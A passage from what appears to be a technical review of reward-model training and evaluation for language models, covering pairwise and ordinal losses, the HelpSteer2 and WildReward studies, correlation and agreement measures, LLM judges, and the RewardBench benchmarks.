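| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
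| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is the same (2.13) for an overly cautious correct prediction and for a mistake on a pair with a slight preference, while the scaled loss is largest for serious mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also tested a scaled loss, with weights of 1, 3 and 10, which it calls "margin". In its role-playing tests, the weights raised the average result from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations.

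None of these losses determines the per-question constant, since they all use the gap between two answers to one question.

### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm et al., 2019) uses the same human ratings of summaries to set up both a regression objective and a pairwise objective. For the pairwise objective, it forms all N(N − 1)/2 pairs from the N summaries of each document. Converting ratings into pairs this way discards the information that could place summaries of different documents on one scale.

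Previously, nobody could compare the two approaches fairly on general questions, because public datasets had either ratings or comparisons. Wang and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, released both for the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each answer in the HelpSteer2 dataset for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then picked the answer they preferred from each pair and indicated how strongly they preferred it. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as too bad to compare.

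Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but they also captured finer differences, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

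The researchers trained all their models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two answers to a prompt is better. The results are averages over its four categories:

| Training | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
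| Standard Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss performed about equally well. Training on ratings first and comparisons second did best, while the reverse order scored 92.2. The researchers then raised the best model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

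Differences of a few tenths are weak evidence because, for each setting, the researchers tested several saved versions of the model and reported the one that did best on RewardBench itself. Some training prompts also overlapped slightly with the benchmark, and removing them lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. The finding that regression can match a Bradley–Terry model on pairs seems more reliable than the exact ranking of the methods.

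RewardBench compares only answers to the same prompt, so these numbers don't test whether the scores share a scale. The score ranges are more informative. The regression model's predictions usually stayed within the annotators' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best combined model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. So although the combined model started from a regression model, the later steps did not preserve that model's scale.

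Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering training data with a fixed threshold, and Bradley–Terry scores only for choosing among answers to the same prompt. That advice is sensible, but a range of 0 to 4 does not guarantee fair comparisons between questions, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no variation in ratings between questions in HelpSteer2.

Mixing the two kinds of data in a single training run can preserve a zero point. Meta's safety annotators recorded which answers were unsafe as well as which one they preferred. Adding a loss based on those safety labels increased the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on pairs rose slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%, so the fixed zero point did not come at the expense of ranking. (The comparison does not include how many safe answers also fell below 0.5.)

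### WildReward and the reactions of users

Regression treats the difference between ratings of 0 and 1 as equal to the difference between ratings of 3 and 4. Ordinal methods assume only that the categories have an order, which suits labels such as "rejected" and "satisfied". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, WildReward, on about 186,000 such labels. Each label applies to a single answer, so the data contain no preference pairs.

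The answers came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, classified the user's reply to each answer into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 replies, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

The researchers therefore looked for hidden approval among the neutral cases. If a neutral case had a question very similar to one with positive feedback within two turns, they relabelled it as positive, which added about 12,310 examples. They also used gpt-oss-120b to find users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels. They then dropped the remaining neutral cases.

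With those 572 corrections, about 0.3% of the data, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal of a sensitive request in 90.4% of test pairs. Without them, the figure fell to 28.5%.

Some of the "user feedback" labels may also reflect the language model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b allowed it to assess the answer itself when the user's message was unclear, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection.

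The four remaining levels get the numbers 1 to 4. For each answer, WildReward estimates three probabilities: that the label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions:

loss = −Σ [t_k × ln P(y > k) + (1 − t_k) × ln(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

Here t_k is 1 if the true label is above *k* and 0 otherwise. The score is the expected value of the label:

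score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. If the true label is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or about 0.84. Adding a constant to all the scores for one question would change these probabilities and therefore the loss, so the labels constrain that constant. The loss doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced, but the score does, because moving up one level always adds 1.

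Peng and colleagues tested calibration on pairs of answers from RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. They fit a logistic curve on half of the pairs to turn the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability that the model had picked the better answer. On the other half, they measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. WildReward's error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model with 8 billion parameters.

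The 2.76% describes margins after curve fitting, so it does not mean that a single score is accurate to within 3%. The comparison with ArmoRM also doesn't isolate the benefit of ordinal training, because ArmoRM was trained on different data. Nor is it a comparison with a pure Bradley–Terry model, since Wang and colleagues class ArmoRM as a regression-style model. The margins are still useful for filtering, as keeping only the pairs with a margin above 0.2 retained about half of them and raised accuracy to 87%.

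A separate test compared answers from different conversations. The researchers took held-out WildChat answers, labelled each accepted or rejected with a similar procedure, and balanced the two groups. Two of the researchers checked about 1,000 cases and removed any where the complaint seemed to reflect personal taste rather than a bad answer, leaving 948. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer outscores a randomly chosen rejected one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

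WildReward separated the two groups significantly better than the conventional reward models. This test is more relevant to pointwise scoring than a benchmark of pairs, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. But only WildReward had trained on the same kind of conversations, with labels from nearly the same procedure. Some questions also draw complaints more often than others, so a model could do well partly by recognizing difficult questions. Training a Bradley–Terry model on WildChat and testing it on the same 948 answers would have shown how much of the advantage came from the ordinal loss.

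### A distribution over scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces the ordinal probabilistic reward model, which gives each answer a probability for every whole number from 1 to 9. The method prompts a language model for a score, then takes the model's probabilities for the nine digits and rescales them to add up to one, so it needs no new output layer. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities.

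Training can use ordinary preference pairs. The probability that the chosen answer wins is the probability that its score, drawn from its distribution, is higher than the rejected answer's:

P(chosen wins) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) × P(rejected score < s)

If the chosen answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the rejected answer has equal chances of a 6 and a 3, the chosen answer scores higher with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Their final scores are 6.2 and 4.5.

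A scale from 1 to 9 doesn't by itself remove the per-question problem. Scores of 8 and 7 predict the same choice as scores of 3 and 2, so a preference pair doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. The prompt helps somewhat because it describes 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good, and a pretrained language model has already learned something about how these words are used.

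To anchor the scale more firmly, the researchers labeled answers "good", "normal" or "bad". In the basic version of their method, a pair with one good and one bad answer gets credit only when the good answer scores 7–9 and the bad one scores 1–3. A 9 for the good answer therefore gets no more credit than a 7. Their full version, *region flooding tuning*, extends the credited combinations from a square to a triangle on the grid of possible scores, so that training again pushes the two scores further apart.

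GPT-4o labelled the quality of answers to general questions, and the researchers downgraded provably wrong answers to mathematics and coding tasks. Six human experts labelled the role-playing conversations, and at least two had to agree. The researchers suspect that the labels for general questions introduced noise on more subjective tasks.

Anchoring reduced ranking accuracy only slightly on average. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average over four benchmarks was 74.2 without the quality labels and 73.9 with them, although RewardBench accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The method also outperformed a simple classifier trained on the same labels, which averaged 70.6 when it used the weighted average of the three classes as its score. In a calibration test using the three quality levels, the error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. But GPT-4o also helped verify the labels for that test, so part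 of the improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4o.

The most direct test of pointwise scoring used 100 good and 100 bad answers that experts had picked by hand, based on accuracy, helpfulness and how well each followed instructions. Without the quality labels, the model generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With the labels, it scored the good answers 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3. This is encouraging because the scores matched their intended meaning without a second answer for comparison. However, clearly good and bad answers are easy to separate, and the test included no middling answers, where a threshold for accepting answers usually has to fall.

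## Studies that compare scores with human ratings

The test on 200 hand-picked answers is a small example of a common study design. Researchers collect answers to a set of questions and ask people to rate or compare them. The reward model scores the same answers, and the researchers calculate how closely its scores agree with people's judgments. If people compared pairs of answers, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. If they rated each answer separately, the usual measure is the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores.

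### Three correlation coefficients

Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when someone plots scores against ratings:

r = covariance of scores and ratings / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of ratings)

To get the covariance, multiply each answer's distance from the mean score by its distance from the mean rating, and average the results. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps. The Kendall correlation counts pairs of answers:

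τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reward model scores them −1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and 4.5. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order. The Pearson correlation is 0.86, the Spearman 0.80 and the Kendall 0.67. Coefficients of different kinds therefore aren't directly comparable. If the top score were 14.5, the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.81 and the other two would stay the same. Without ties, the Kendall correlation is twice the accuracy on pairs minus one, so 67% accuracy corresponds to a Kendall correlation of only 0.34.

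Adding 10 to every score, or doubling them all, changes none of these coefficients, so even a high correlation doesn't give a single score a fixed meaning. But adding a different constant to each question's scores changes a correlation calculated over answers to many questions.

### Agreement between people

Raters disagree, so even a perfect score would not match every judgement. The percentage of agreement is hard to compare between studies because some agreement happens by chance, especially when there are few options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

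κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters choose between two equally popular options and agree 80% of the time, chance agreement is 50% and Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0.6. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters. Meta used a related coefficient, Gwet's AC2, to measure agreement among three annotators who compared the helpfulness of Llama 2's answers with those of other chatbots. According to the paper *Llama 2*, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two chatbots were closely matched.

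Agreement between human raters is a useful yardstick for a reward model, but the model can agree with raters more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), while a model that always picks the better answer agrees with a rater 85% of the time, because only the rater makes mistakes.

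The number of raters also affects how closely scores can match human ratings. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and their errors are independent and equally large, a perfect measure of quality would have a correlation of 0.71 with one rater and 0.87 with the average of three. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be fairly close to the limit with one rater but well short of it with three.

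### Meta's plot of scores against ratings

Meta made an early and influential claim that a reward model trained on pairs of answers also works on single answers. Its researchers collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety, and had three annotators rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. They then plotted the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores at each rating. They concluded that the scores were well calibrated with human preferences, and that this confirmed "the relevance of using our reward as a point-wise metric".

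Meta's researchers compared average scores to choose among versions of the chatbot, and they interpreted falling scores on newer batches of prompts as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. Because they worried about Goodhart's law, they also ran a second reward model, trained on public data, as a check. They saw no divergence between the scores and human preferences.

The claim of calibration is based on the plot, without a correlation coefficient. The average score can rise steadily with the rating even when the correlation is fairly weak. Suppose the average score rises by 0.3 for each rating point, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores of equally rated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the Pearson correlation is 0.83, and an answer rated 5 outscores an answer rated 4 about 76% of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions). If that standard deviation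 is 1, the line of averages stays the same and the band around it widens, but the correlation falls to 0.41 and the answer rated 5 scores higher only 58% of the time.

The averages also combine answers to different prompts. If easy prompts tend to get both better answers and higher scores, the line will rise even if the model ranks answers to the same prompt no better than chance. The plot shows the average score for each rating, but someone using the metric has a score and wants to know the likely rating, which also depends on how common good answers are.

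Meta had also trained its reward models on about 1.4 million comparisons made under the company's own guidelines. Their scores may match human ratings less closely when raters follow other guidelines or when the answers come from other systems. The plot is decent evidence that the scores contained some information about the quality of individual answers, but weak evidence that any single score was reliable.

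### Scorers trained on forum votes

Expert comparisons of long answers are expensive, so two projects in 2023 used votes from question-and-answer forums instead. In *WebGLM*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) built a system that searches the web, writes several answers with citations, and uses a reward model to pick one. They trained the reward model on 249,000 comparison pairs, which they derived from thumbs-up counts on answers to 93,000 questions.

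The raw votes needed a lot of cleaning. An early scorer gave longer answers higher scores than better ones, so the researchers cut long answers to the median length for the question and dropped any shorter than half the median. Scorers also performed poorly when trained on pairs with similar numbers of votes, so the researchers kept only pairs more than five places apart in the ranking. Held-out pairs chosen this way are therefore easier to judge than two answers with similar rankings. After training, the researchers standardized the scores against those of the training answers.

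Fifteen graders with master's-level education rated answers to 272 questions. WebGLM averaged 2.81 out of 3 for correctness, compared with 2.89 for the largest WebGPT model and 2.10 for a WebGPT model of similar size. In a blind ranking on 200 of these questions, WebGLM beat a human-written answer 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest WebGPT model. These are good results for a cheap system, but they depend on its search and text generator as well as its scorer, so they don't show how much the scorer contributed.

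Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found that a model trained only on upvotes from the Stack Exchange forums gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. They therefore added training pairs of answers based on principles they call axioms. For example, an answer to the question should score higher than an answer to a related question, and an answer based on relevant search results should score higher than a version with corrupted facts. The resulting model had only about 220 million parameters.

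For the test, the researchers wrote 500 difficult questions with no single right answer and collected answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and a smaller model called Vicuna, some of them written with the help of web searches. At least three annotators compared each pair of answers, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The axiomatic model agreed with the majority on 66.8% of pairs, GPT-4 on 65.4%, and the model trained only on upvotes on 38.3%. Guessing would be expected to give 50%, and reversing all of the upvote model's choices would have given about 62%. The model had learned a real pattern in the votes, but that pattern misled it on answers written by language models.

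The axiomatic model's small lead over GPT-4 is less convincing. GPT-4 called 8.9% of the pairs ties, and if these were counted as misses, splitting them evenly instead would raise its agreement with people to about 70%. Agreement also depended heavily on which systems had written the answers. When comparing GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's, the axiomatic model agreed with people 82% of the time, but people preferred GPT-4's answer in 94% of those pairs, so always choosing GPT-4's answer would have matched their choices more often. For the other pairings, the model agreed with people between 60% and 73% of the time.

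Rosset and colleagues' axiomatic model agreed fairly well with one group of annotators but did much worse on 17,622 of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, where it picked the preferred answer 58.1% of the time. Always picking the longer answer scored 56.7%. A version of the model with 7 billion parameters, trained with margins based on GPT-4's scores, reached 61.3%. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project reached 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT comparisons.

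### Closely matched answers

Later reward models are much larger, but they also do poorly at comparing long answers of similar quality. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested 17 metrics on 7,323 comparisons between answers to 1,618 questions. The 6,130 English comparisons use questions from Reddit, and the 1,193 Chinese ones use questions from exam papers. To make the comparisons hard, they paired human answers with similar votes or exam marks, and generated other answers with two language models of comparable ability.

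Each comparison came with a reference answer that experts had checked. Two annotators decided which answer covered the reference's key points better, or declared a tie, with a kappa of about 0.65. Three other people with doctorates then did the same task to provide a human baseline. The table averages the English and Chinese accuracies for a selection of the metrics:

| Method | All comparisons | Ties removed |
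|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 79.9% | – |
| o1-mini (LLM judge) | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| RM-R1, Qwen version | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 54.0% | 57.6% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| Answer length | 47.7% | 49.8% |

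The Skywork models are conventional reward models that output one number, while the RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before choosing. The Skywork scores almost never tie, so the last column compares them more fairly. Even in that column, they did about as well as word matching. The same two models score roughly 70% to 75% on general benchmarks of answer pairs.

Fan and colleagues gave every metric the reference answer, so this was not a reference-free test. The Skywork models had been trained on general preferences and may never have learned to use a reference. The annotators also judged answers by their overlap with the reference, which is a narrower criterion than ordinary preference. A reward model that scored a clear, friendly answer above a more complete one would do worse on this test, even if most readers also preferred the clear, friendly answer.

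Still, difficult pairs and noisy labels don't explain the whole gap, because people reached 79.9% on the same task. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model also agreed with GPT-4o on the English comparisons only about as often as expected by chance (κ = −0.02), so the two were not simply making the same mistakes. These results are a strong reason not to use a general reward model to decide which of two similar long answers is more factually complete.

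### Scoring with and without supporting text

A reward model that sees only the question and the answer can check facts only against what it learned in training. The most direct evidence of how much this weakens its scoring comes from experiments with retrieved passages, the documents that a system finds before it answers. A passage gives the model something to check claims against, but it differs from a reference answer because it may contain irrelevant material and doesn't show what a good answer looks like.

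Rosset and colleagues tested their model on pairs in which ChatGPT had written one answer with search results and the other without. The 220-million-parameter model preferred the answer based on search results 53.4% of the time when it wasn't given those results and 79.0% of the time when it was. The increase may partly reflect a preference for overlapping text, since the preferred answer drew on the same search results. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell slightly, from 74.3% without the search results to 72.1% with them.

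In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. They used 4,000 pairs based on an existing question-answering dataset. The language model DeepSeek-V3 labelled candidate answers for relevance and for whether the documents supported them. It could use the dataset's reference answers for this labelling, but the finished reward model doesn't need them.

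On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that combines human annotations with answers altered by a model, the best new model, with 24 billion parameters, chose the right answer 75.2% of the time. The two Skywork models, trained on 80,000 general pairs, scored 59.4% and 59.7%. The difference was greatest when the passages did not contain the answer and the right response was to decline. The new model chose the refusal in 81.6% of these cases, while the Skywork models did so in 8.0% and 23.2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the Skywork models strongly favored unsupported answers over honest refusals.

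When Coman and colleagues trained their models without passages, accuracy fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%. But they also stopped using the labels for factual support when choosing the training pairs for these models, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing passages alone.

A second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, gave the opposite ranking. On its 1,485 synthetic pairs, the general reward models scored 67.3% to 74.1% and the specialised ones 59.2% to 63.1%. Removing the passages lowered the general models' scores by 3 to 5 points and raised the specialised models' scores by 3 to 8. Coman and colleagues argue that the benchmark mostly tests general preferences and that many of its passages are unhelpful. This is plausible, since a general model still scored 70.0% without passages. But the specialised models may also have learned patterns that work on their own 4,000 pairs and fail on pairs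 built differently.

The removal test on the general models is the cleanest comparison because it used the same models and pairs throughout. It suggests a loss of only a few points, at least for models that never learned to use passages much. The loss could be much larger for a model that can use them, on questions where the better answer depends on the facts.

People can agree without a reference. The specialists hired by Xu and colleagues in 2023 agreed 80% of the time without one, which would be a kappa of about 0.6 if both options were equally common. The *LFQA-E* annotators, who had references, reached about 0.65. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the similar agreement suggests that expertise can replace much of what a reference provides. A reward model that scores without a reference has to get that expertise from its training.

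### Correlation within a question and overall

A correlation between scores and labels over many questions depends both on how well the scores show which questions received better answers on average and on how well they show which answers to the same question are better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two by splitting each score and each label into the question's average and the answer's deviation from that average.

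In this example, three questions have two answers each, and two hypothetical models score them:

| Answer | Label | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, better answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Easy question, worse answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Medium question, better answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium question, worse answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hard question, better answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
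| Hard question, worse answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Overall correlation** | | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| **Within-question correlation** | | −1 | 1 |

Model 1 ranks the questions correctly by how good their answers are, but always scores the worse of a question's two answers higher. Model 2 always scores the better answer higher, but ranks the questions in reverse order. Anyone who judged the models by their overall correlation would choose Model 1, which is useless for best-of-n selection.

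The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

r = r_between × √(B_s × B_l) + r_within × √(W_s × W_l)

B_s and B_l are the shares of variance in the scores and labels that lie between questions, and W_s and W_l are the shares within questions. In the example, 96% of the variance in both the scores and the labels lies between questions, so Model 1's correlation is 1 × 0.96 − 1 × 0.04 = 0.92.

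Landesberg applied this to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The labels were existing scores from the dataset, which Landesberg took as given, rather than new human ratings.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall, but only 0.27 within questions. About 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels was between questions. Under the formula, the within-question part therefore contributes 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. Nearly all the rest comes from agreement about which questions had better answers on average, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

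To measure the practical effect, the study used the judge for best-of-four selection and calculated its recovery:

recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average of the best answers − average of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than picking at random, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and it chose the best answer 31.6% of the time.

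Five other judges, tested on about 500 of the prompts, showed the same pattern to different degrees:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-question correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The gap therefore occurs with more than one judge, although the best judge did well on both measures. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain in this setting requires a within-question correlation of about 0.42.

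The choice of answers also strongly affects the results. When the study added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. This is a reason not to compare correlations from studies with different mixtures of answers. It also helps explain why a model can easily separate hand-picked good and bad answers but do poorly on pairs like those in *LFQA-E*.

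### What carries over to reward models

Landesberg did not test reward models and extends the argument to them only by analogy. The decomposition is arithmetic, so it applies to any score. The calibration result also applies to reward models. Isotonic regression, which cannot reverse the order of two answers, raised the judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 points.

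The overall correlation is even less informative for a reward model trained on pairs, because it depends on the per-question constants. Model 2 in the example would become a perfect scorer with the right constant added for each question. A model with a poor overall correlation may therefore still be excellent at ranking answers to the same question. When the labels hardly vary between questions, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in HelpSteer2, differences in the model's average score between questions can only weaken the overall correlation.

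Reward models mostly avoid the problem of ties, because their continuous scores are seldom equal. As a judge, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, which left many selections to chance. Some of GPT-5's weakness came from this coarse scale. When asked to compare two answers directly, it picked the better one in 78.5% of the pairs where its separate scores had tied but the labels had not. Direct comparison raised its recovery on 7,000 pairs from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a smaller test with four answers to each of 40 prompts, however, direct comparison lowered its recovery from 79.8% to 68.6%.

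Finer scores are useful only if the small differences between them reflect quality. In one of the study's calibration methods, answer length broke many ties. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the judges' agreement with the labels on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points. A reward model that scores two answers 1.71 and 1.70 avoids a tie, but picking the higher-scored answer may be no better than picking at random.

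The figures of 0.47, 0.27 and 21% describe one judge on one set of answers, so they are not estimates for reward models. To find out whether the rise in Meta's plot came from differences between prompts or between answers to the same prompt, researchers would need to collect ratings of several answers to each prompt and calculate the two correlations separately.

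## Benchmarks built from answers to the same question

Most published results on reward models come from benchmarks, which need no new human ratings. A benchmark contains prompts with two or more answers each, and the best answer to each prompt is established in advance. The reward model scores every answer separately and earns a point if the best one gets the highest score.

Accuracy, the share of points a reward model earns, doesn't depend on the per-question constant. Adding a different random number to the model's scores for each question would leave its accuracy unchanged. Accuracy doesn't depend on the unit of the scale either, so multiplying every score by 100 wouldn't change it.

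The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. It consists of pairs of answers in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. According to its paper, the worse answer has a subtle flaw that people can verify, such as a bug or a false statement. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the top models agreed with the benchmark's labels 94% of the time. That high agreement leaves little room to tell good models apart.

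### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from public tests, so it was hard to rule out that a model did well because it had been trained on them.

In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to beat all three wrong answers. If a model beats each one 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it beats all three only 73% of the time.

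The last column shows the scores of the leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
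| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The overall score, 84.1, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a single Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a single Focus prompt.

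The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. Malik and colleagues checked every math item by hand. For instruction following, they checked the answers with programs and took all four answers to each question from the same language model, so that the answers would differ mainly in whether they obeyed the instruction. For factuality, they used two language models to label the answers and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. The factuality set contains both natural errors and errors a language model made on request, and they found that the natural ones were harder for reward models to detect.

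A near-perfect Focus score is weak evidence that a reward model can compare answers to the same question, because the wrong answers in Focus respond to a reworded question. An older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 96.2 on Focus, but in Fan and colleagues' tests, a Skywork model of the same size did little better than word matching on long answers of similar quality.

### The Ties subset

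Some questions have many equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. The Ties subset tests whether a reward model scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two tests. Here are invented scores from three models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
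|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Spread among right answers** | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Lowest right score minus highest wrong score** | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Model 1 passes both tests. Model 2 passes only the first, because it scores "red" and "violet" much further apart than "violet" and "brown". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its margin of 4.0 means 98% of people would prefer "red" to "violet". Model 3 fails both tests. All three models would earn the point on an ordinary item that paired "red" with the two wrong answers.

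Ties is the only part of the benchmark that uses the size of the margins, but it doesn't test the per-question constant. Both quantities in the last two rows are differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so the constant cancels. Doubling all the scores would double both quantities, so the verdicts wouldn't change.

Viswanathan and colleagues report an early Skywork model's scores for answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, got −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, got −18.8. Any threshold low enough to accept Farah would also accept Sock, so knowing the constant for this question wouldn't help.

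They also prove that scores can be perfectly accurate and still have this kind of arbitrariness. In their model, quality comes in steps, and each answer's score includes a bias of less than half a step in either direction, so better answers always outscore worse ones. But if the bias is equally likely to take any value in that range, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than a fifth of a step 64% of the time.

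A reward model learns to predict people's choices, and people may choose Djokovic more often because they have heard of him. A model could then fail a Ties item by predicting those choices accurately. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that such preferences reflect personal context or bias, not a difference in how useful the answers are. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure quality, but it makes the Ties score a poor test of how well margins predict choices.

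To fix this, they propose scoring each answer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then grouping answers whose scores differ little compared with the variation this produces. On the Ties subset, this made the scores of equally good answers more alike, but it separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat less well.

### Leading results in 2026

The top score seems to have changed little since 2025. Viswanathan and colleagues put it at 84% in June 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026), from the same month, lists the same Skywork model first among conventional reward models, at 84.1. The next-best system in that comparison, which scores answers against written criteria, reached 82.3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The best general-purpose LLM judge that Malik and colleagues tested, the 2025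 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5, but current models may do much better.

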